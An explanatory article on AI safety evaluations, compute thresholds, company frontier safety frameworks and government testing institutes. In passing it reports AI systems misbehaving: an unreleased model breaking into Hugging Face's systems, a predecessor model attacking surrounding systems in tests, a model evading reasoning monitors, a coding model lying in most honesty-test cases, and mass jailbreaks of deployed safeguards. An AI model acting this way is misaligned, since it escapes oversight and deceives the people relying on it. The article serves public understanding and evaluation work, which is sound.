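# Voluntary and mandatory AI safety evaluations, and how companies and governments use the results

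## What a safety evaluation is, and what makes it voluntary or mandatory

A safety evaluation of an AI system is a structured test of what the system can do, what it tends to do, and what people can make it do despite its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that prevent misuse or harm. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers), limits on who gets access, and security against theft of the model. Most of the tests that matter for law and policy concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

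Companies use the results of safety evaluations to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which protections. Governments use them to learn what the newest models can do and, in a few places, to decide what a company may sell. Much of this is voluntary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared by more than a hundred experts, counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and found only a few jurisdictions beginning to turn such practices into law. Legal duties have grown since then, most visibly in the European Union, which began enforcing its testing rules for the most capable models in August 2026.

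### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get the best out of it. Testers might ask a model to help plan a virology experiment and compare its advice with that of trained scientists. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that frontier language models have already surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop laboratory protocols in virology. The same skill could help a vaccine laboratory or a person trying to make a weapon, so a high score is a reason to look more closely at who can use the model and how, rather than a fault in the model.

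A tendency test (researchers also say "propensity") examines how a model behaves when nobody is pushing it towards its limits. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of a system that can write malicious code but does so only when asked. A test of coding skill would show that the system can write such code, but not whether it tends to do so unprompted.

In a safeguard test, testers act as attackers. Suppose a model could explain how to make a nerve agent but is trained to refuse. Testers reword the request, wrap it in a story or split it into harmless-looking pieces, and record how much effort it takes to get the answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that one large competition of this kind found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. Safeguard tests matter most when a capability test has already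 found that a model can do something dangerous, because a failed refusal does little harm if the model can't give useful help with nerve agents in the first place.

The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body now named the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has described two methods that are used in sequence. Automated question sets give a baseline by covering many topics in little depth. Subject experts then use the results to guide red-teaming, in which they spend time probing the model's abilities and trying to break its safeguards. These methods can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but they can't prove that it is safe, because a more skilled or more patient attacker may succeed where the testers failed. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst that could happen.

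### Who runs the test

Developers usually test their own models. They have the fullest access, including to versions without safeguards, and can start testing during training, long before outsiders see the model. They also have a commercial interest in a good result. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI rules by a Washington think tank, recounts how the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

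A developer can instead use an outside evaluator. This provides a second opinion, but the evaluator depends on the developer for access and often for payment. Illinois requires outside evaluation, while California only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside assessor.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for governments to run their own tests: developers' safety research follows no common standard of quality, and tests that bear on national security require very sensitive knowledge. A company cannot easily check whether its model reveals weapons secrets if none of its staff are allowed to know them. The institute, now the AI Security Institute, says its tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, the ability to act autonomously, safeguards and effects on society. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards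 and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 overview on the OECD's AI policy site, counts eleven jurisdictions that have since set up similar bodies.

Running a test and deciding what to do about the results are separate jobs. A government laboratory may find a serious problem but have no power to do more than tell the developer. A regulator with wide powers over a model may rely entirely on tests that the developer ran.

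### Four questions behind "voluntary" and "mandatory"

Because testing, disclosure and decision can fall to different parties, a single label for the whole arrangement tends to mislead. Four questions give a more exact picture, and they apply equally to a company's own policy, a statute or a permit scheme for driverless cars:

1. **Who must test?** A rule may oblige the developer, an outside evaluator or an official body to run the evaluation, or it may oblige nobody.
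2. **Who sees the result?** It may stay inside the company, go to an authority in confidence, or reach the public in full or in summary.
3. **What must follow from it?** A bad result may bind the developer to add safeguards or hold the model back, or it may bind no one to do anything.
4. **What happens after release?** Someone may have to watch the system in use, report accidents and test again, or the duties may end on launch day.

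Evaluation schemes are often mandatory in some respects and voluntary in others. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable models must evaluate them but may do the evaluations themselves. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a framework under which companies may give the government early access to their models. Testing under this framework is formally voluntary, but a company that refuses might still face consequences.

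Voluntary commitments can also carry legal weight. Companies can choose whether to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they must meet the legal duties it covers. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) accepts adherence to the code as a straightforward way to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't follow the code must demonstrate compliance in other ways, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

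### The ladder of official consequences

The third question has the widest range of answers, from complete freedom for the developer to removal of the product.

| Consequence | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The developer may act on the result or ignore it | A company tests a model privately and keeps the findings |
| Publication | The developer must make its methods or results public | California's law on frontier developers |
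| Notification | The developer must inform an authority but need not wait for approval | A developer tells the European Commission that its model has crossed the EU's compute threshold |
| Conditions on release | The developer may offer the system only with certain safeguards, or only to certain users | A regulator requires stronger protection against misuse |
| Permission | The developer may not release or operate the system until an authority agrees | California's permits for driverless cars |
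| Withdrawal | The developer must take a released system off the market | The European Commission's power to require a recall |

Requirements to publish or notify are disclosure duties, under which the developer has to reveal something but does not need anyone's approval. A rule that forbids release or operation without prior official consent is licensing. If developers wait for official consent even though no law requires it, the arrangement is de facto licensing, and someone who read only the statute would think it much less binding than it is in practice.

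Fines are separate from the ladder because they punish a developer for breaking a duty, whatever the test found. A company could be fined for failing to evaluate a harmless model, but not for releasing a dangerous one if it had met every duty that applied. The EU combines fines with the upper rungs. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

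The timing of an evaluation matters as much as the severity of the possible harm. Before release, an authority can still prevent harm but has only laboratory results, so duties centre on testing, notification and permission. After release, there is evidence from real use, but some of the harm may already have happened, so duties centre on monitoring, incident reports, repeat tests and recall. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* recommends testing throughout a system's life, because performance in a controlled setting can differ from performance in real use. Systems also change as developers update models and customers retrain them or connect them to tools that the original testers never tried.

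It can be unclear when a model has been released, because a company may use it internally for months before selling it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use already counts as placing a model on the EU market if the model is used in a process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights.

### Compute thresholds: deciding which models to test

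A law that requires testing has to identify the models it covers before anyone has tested them. Lawmakers in the EU and several US states do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The threshold applies to the total number of operations in training, not the number per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

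For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, explains where the six comes from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

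Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model is well above the EU's threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models, 10²⁵ FLOP, and well below California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold. The shortcut formula is accurate enough for this purpose. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a real model of about this size, Erben and colleagues compared the formula's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of roughly 6%. The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, which would not move the example across either threshold.

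A developer can also calculate the number of operations used in training from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. With 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40% of that rate, the model in the example would take about 64 days to train. Erben and colleagues prefer this method for regulation because it does not require a company to reveal its model's design.

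A model that crosses the EU threshold is presumed to have capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the same notice that the presumption is wrong. The Commission says it can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

Compute is appealing mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training begins, while a capability test requires an existing model. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can help verify it without seeing the company's secrets. It also rises with the cost of training, so a compute threshold spares small firms. Most importantly, models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is the best available first filter and should trigger closer scrutiny, but should not generally determine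 which safeguards a model needs. The reason, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), is that capability is already an imperfect proxy for risk, and compute is a less direct one.

That distance shows up in several ways. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only the active ones count in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that activates 50 billion per token would need just 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same 15 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds. Further training after the main run can improve a model as much as five to twenty times the training compute would, according to research that Heim and Koessler cite, and it usually takes very little compute by comparison. Developers can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute used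 to train the larger model need not count towards the smaller one's total.

The most awkward gap in training-compute thresholds is that they leave out computation at the time of use. A model can often solve harder problems if it works through more steps or makes many attempts at an answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability which would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the developer uses more computation when the model runs. The numbers are illustrative, but a hundredfold reduction would take a model from California's threshold to well below the EU's. Ansari still regards thresholds as a useful pre-screen. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls them shortsighted because she considers the link between compute and risk uncertain and fast-changing. Heim and Koessler also expect the link to weaken. The remaining dispute is over whether anything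 else could sort models so early, and critics have not yet offered a measure that is as easy to take before a model exists.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as AI develops. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, according to CSIS. The true numbers are probably higher, because developers seldom publish the figure. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold would keep regulators' attention on the leading models. But better training methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, which is an argument for lowering it. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when changes in technology make it necessary. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model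 providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to cross the threshold within months.

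## Company safety frameworks: developers set the tests and judge the results

Lawmakers can use compute to identify which models need testing, but developers have mostly decided for themselves which dangers to test for, how bad a result must be to require action, and what action to take. A company publishes these choices in a frontier safety framework, a policy that links test results to safeguards and release decisions. The first frameworks appeared after companies made a round of commitments to governments in 2023 and before they made another in 2024.

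### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test their models before release for risks such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also promised to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run, and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do. Nine more companies signed over the following year. The commitments did not define a bad result or require any response to one, so a company could find a serious problem, release the model anyway and still have kept its promise on testing.

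In 2023, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed that companies commit in advance to specific protections if a model reached a specific level of ability. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December.

Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The signatories pledged to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This went well beyond the White House text, because a bad enough result was now supposed to stop a release. But each company still set its own thresholds, and there was no penalty for breaking the pledge.

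By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul pledge had published a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. All twelve describe protections for released models, but only nine include conditions for halting a release and only eight include conditions for halting development. Cohere, Magic and NVIDIA had no conditions for halting a release, despite having signed the pledge.

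### How a test result becomes a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts with a threat model, a description of how someone could use an AI model's help to cause severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks a danger most closely only if the path to harm is plausible and measurable, the harm would be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. In 2025 biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met these criteria. Political persuasion did not, and OpenAI moved it to its ordinary usage rules. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from its Google DeepMind laboratory, keeps harmful manipulation on the list. If a company leaves a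 danger off its list, it sets no threshold for that danger, so no test of it can hold up a release under the framework.

The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes realistic. OpenAI sets two for each danger, High and Critical. In biology, it rates a model High if the model gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. It rates a model Critical if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development, because a thief, a malicious employee or the model itself could cause harm before any customer has access.

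Testers can't ethically let a novice try to build a weapon, so they rely on indirect measures. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model and sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold. When it needs more evidence, it can use slower methods such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluations. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. Google also sets "alert thresholds", which should flag a model that might reach a critical level before its next full assessment.

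Developers and outside groups can disagree about how often to repeat the full assessment. In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, reports that Google first told the group its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that it had run further ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Google's framework at the time called for a new assessment after "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Under the April 2026 version, Google must also believe that the improvement could materially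 undermine its reasons for accepting the risk, which leaves more room for judgement about when to test again.

At OpenAI, the test results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders. The panel decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it may weigh other evidence against the scores. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report on the safeguards. They list the ways the harm could happen, match each to a protection and give evidence that the protection works. For example, they might argue that terrorists could not misuse a model because it reliably refuses to help them, because monitors would catch misuse in time, or because only trusted customers have access. The panel then recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards, and the company's leadership decides.

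### OpenAI's first Critical model

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for a model called Astra. That rating applies, for instance, to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

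The April 2025 framework contained no safeguard standard for Critical models. It required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified one. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. On August 18, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. Meanwhile, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks.

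OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) confirmed the Critical rating and set out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Under expert supervision, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. These tasks are far closer to the real danger than a question-and-answer test would be, and the results left little doubt about the rating.

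The evidence for the safeguards was more mixed. When OpenAI tested whether the models could be tricked into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, the predecessor tried to attack surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI judged this evidence sufficient, limited the most advanced cyber functions to selected testers and released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. The release relied partly on monitors that read Astra's reasoning, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued that day, acknowledged that the model could sometimes evade them when testers told it to try.

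The framework led OpenAI to delay parts of the work, add protections and tell the public why. But the company was working out what a Critical model required in the same weeks that it was judging whether Astra met the requirement, and no outsider had to agree with either judgement.

### Who decides, and who may make exceptions

At all three companies, executives or internal bodies make the final decision. The companies differ more in who can step in afterwards and in the exceptions they allow. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out its framework, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outside trustees who can choose members of the company's board.

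| Company | Who makes the final decision | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Trust | If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk from other developers' models, the board and the Trust must approve the risk report |
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a person the chief executive names; the board may reverse the decision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones, under published conditions |
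| Google | Google's internal governance bodies | A low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, may skip the full assessment if the responsible body accepts the risk |

OpenAI's advisory panel has limited power, because the company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. Anthropic's trustees have somewhat more power. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they can demand an outside review of a risk report, and they must approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and it publishes its own findings. If the trustees do not demand a review, one is compulsory only when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions.

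All three companies let the behaviour of rivals affect how much protection they require. This is sensible because blocking dangerous questions on one model prevents little harm if anyone can download an equally capable model with no safeguards. But companies that measure themselves against each other can all lower their standards together. OpenAI tries to limit this risk with conditions for lowering a safeguard. It must first confirm that the rival's release has really happened, announce the change and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and it must stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic relies on the additional approvals. Google treats the safeguards on other public models as an ordinary consideration when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

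### Two biology thresholds at Anthropic

Anthropic's 2026 decisions about biology show that a company still has to use a lot of judgement after it has written down its thresholds. Anthropic's policy has a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new ones. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophe, and then use it.

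Anthropic's higher threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace the expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit to design and use a new weapon. Anthropic has in mind weapons whose effects could equal or exceed those of COVID-19. The current wording dates from May 2026. In 2025, the higher threshold covered models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

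In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document that accompanies the model, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. The company had explained in February that it could no longer argue its models were below that threshold, because they passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily (Anthropic, 2026). Passing those tests could not establish that the danger was high, though, because a model may know the right answers and still be unable to get a beginner through weeks of laboratory work.

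Laboratory trials have not yet settled how much AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of real laboratory tasks with or without AI help. About 5% of those with AI completed the core set, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not significant. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested models from mid-2025, several generations behind the ones that Anthropic was judging by the autumn of 2026. Anthropic says that more powerful models are available by the time a laboratory study ends.

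Anthropic called the results ambiguous and, as a precaution, applied the protections for the lower threshold, which it had first switched on in May 2025. They include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards, and tighter security for model weights. Caution was an easy choice once these safeguards existed. Wrongly concluding that a model has reached the threshold costs some money and blocks some legitimate biology questions, while wrongly concluding that it hasn't could leave a dangerous model unprotected.

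In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews the safety documents of major models, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance. That doubt is hard to answer because testing whether a model can stand in for a world-leading weapons scientist would require such scientists to take part and, for a complete test, building a weapon. Testers have to rely on partial tasks and expert opinion. These can track gradual improvement, but if a model suddenly became able to combine the tasks, its scores on each one might hardly change.

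If a model crossed the higher threshold, Anthropic would have to extend protections at least as strong as the existing ones to more kinds of use, and share the most worrying routes to harm with policymakers. Crossing it would not by itself require the company to withhold the model. Anthropic recommends more for the industry as a whole, including security that could stop well-resourced thieves, but as a result of its February rewrite, it does not promise to meet those recommendations alone.

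### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Until 2026, Anthropic had the firmest commitment of the three. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the commitment as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability.

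Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, replaced this with two lists: protections that Anthropic plans to apply whatever other developers do, and measures that it thinks every leading developer should take. Anthropic says of the measures in the second list that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also publishes a safety roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments, and a report every three to six months on the overall risk of its models.

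Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk, and its own protections fall short of theirs. Neither duty applies in a close race if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it may still pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

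The definition of that model therefore decides when the strictest promises apply, and Anthropic has changed it twice since February. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the speed of AI progress. Doubling the speed means two years of progress in one. Suppose that a normal year brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency:

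normal year: 3 × 3 = 9-fold progress

year at double speed: 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress

Anthropic also specified that steady overall progress does not meet the second test, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. For example, the test would not be met if AI research tools became extremely powerful just as other sources of progress ran out.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the February rewrite. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others to act when a model neared a threshold. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. No single company could provide some of the protections that the old policy implied for later models. For example, the highest level of security for model weights described by the research organisation RAND is "currently not possible". Anthropic's main argument was that if it paused while others carried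 on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It also said the old policy had succeeded in some ways, since it had pushed the company to develop better classifiers for dangerous biology questions and other companies had adopted similar frameworks.

Gallagher sees the same events as proof that companies drop safety promises when they become inconvenient, as the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024. She cites Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

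Karnofsky's account supports arguments both for and against the softer policy. If a finding of danger forces a company to stop while its rivals carry on, the people who interpret the tests have a strong reason not to find any, so a softer policy may well produce more honest reports. But it also gives outsiders much less to hold the company to. They could previously ask whether the safeguards were in place, whereas now they mostly have to judge whether Anthropic's explanation is convincing. The risk reports make that easier to judge than it would have been before, and at least 200 employees see each report in full. But if the company candidly reports a high risk and goes ahead anyway, readers have no promise to cite against it.

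### Scoring companies against their promises

Researchers have tried to measure how much safety frameworks commit companies to, and whether companies do what they promise. On the first question, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

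Low marks against the standards of nuclear power are unsurprising in such a young industry, so it is fairer to compare companies with the best practice in their own field. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median was 20%. Most companies could improve there by copying one another, without waiting for better science. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. The study scored what companies wrote, not what they did, and it predates the 2026 versions of the Anthropic and Google frameworks.

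In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on it. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score the same as one with none. The percentages can't be compared with those of Stelling and colleagues, because the White House promises were much easier to meet than the aviation industry's standards.

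Companies also report some of their own failures. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It considered the risk minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Roughly once a year, it now commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures, but not on whether its decisions were right.

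No outside body settles more serious disputes, and in two cases the company that wrote the rule also decided what it meant. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, it released a coding model a week later that lied in 71.9% of cases, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model built for coding. Gallagher also says that OpenAI broke its own framework with a coding model in February 2026. OpenAI disputes this, saying the framework's wording was ambiguous.

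### How a voluntary promise can become enforceable

In the United States, a company can face legal action for breaking a voluntary public promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a law required the claim.

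The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook told users that they could keep information private and then allowed others to see it. In a 2012 settlement with the FTC, the company accepted an order that banned further misrepresentations. The agency later concluded that Facebook had violated the order, and the company paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019. Large fines like this usually come at the second stage, after the first case has turned a voluntary statement into a binding order and the company has broken that order.

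The same reasoning could apply to a safety framework. If a developer announced that it never released models above a certain threshold without particular safeguards, and then released one without them, the FTC could argue that the announcement was deceptive. It would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, which may be harder than in a privacy case because few people read a safety framework before they choose a chatbot. Businesses that buy AI for sensitive work might be more likely to read one.

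In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation, begun that summer, of possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These records would let it compare what the companies told the public with what they did. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

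Consumer-protection law works best against precise promises, and many frameworks contain few of them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. A promise to consider a pause is hard to enforce because the company breaks it only by never considering one. California, New York and Illinois have gone further by requiring large developers to publish frameworks, but companies have kept their fuller policies somewhat separate from their legal duties. Anthropic wrote a separate, thinner document to comply with California's law, according to Gallagher. OpenAI (2026) published a companion document for the Californian and European rules in May 2026, and noted that some practices in its main framework go beyond what the law requires.

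## Government testing by agreement: the UK and US institutes

Under its own framework, a developer both runs the tests and judges the results. Since 2023 the British and American governments have each had an institute that tests many of the same models, often before release. Neither institute has a legal right to see a model, so both rely on agreements with developers, who get free advice from government specialists in weapons and cyberattacks.

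### How the institutes began

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, the year it hosted the first international AI safety summit. The institute is a directorate of the science ministry and has no regulatory powers. In its first year it evaluated 16 models and worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to its *Fourth progress report*.

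The American institute grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing. By October 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it was called CAISI when it did nearly all the work described here.

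The British institute is much larger than CAISI, the American one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year, $10 million government loan, which brings the American total to about $15 million. It puts British funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff.

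### What developers share, and on what terms

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding with the American institute. These gave it access to new models "both before and after their public release", Communications of the ACM reported. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest ways to make the models safer.

CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and announced that it had renegotiated its two earlier agreements. Officials had become alarmed in April, when Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

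Under the terms NIST described, CAISI may test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Microsoft agreed to develop shared datasets and testing procedures with government scientists, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the company signed a similar agreement with UK AISI.

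Much less is public about confidentiality. In its announcement, NIST did not specify how long before release a developer must hand over a model, what CAISI must keep secret, or whether a company can block publication of a result. Transformer reported that later in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described the new agreements.

UK AISI's agreements don't always prevent it from naming a model or discussing an early version. In November 2025 it published findings on three named Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. It often withholds names, though. Raconteur, a British business magazine, counted only two detailed evaluations among the institute's publications, alongside results for 22 anonymous models. The anonymous results show that testers broke the safeguards of every model, but they would do little to help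 a customer choose between two chatbots.

### A joint test, from access to repair

In their best-documented joint work, the UK and US institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The classifiers are programs that screen conversations with Anthropic's models for dangerous content.

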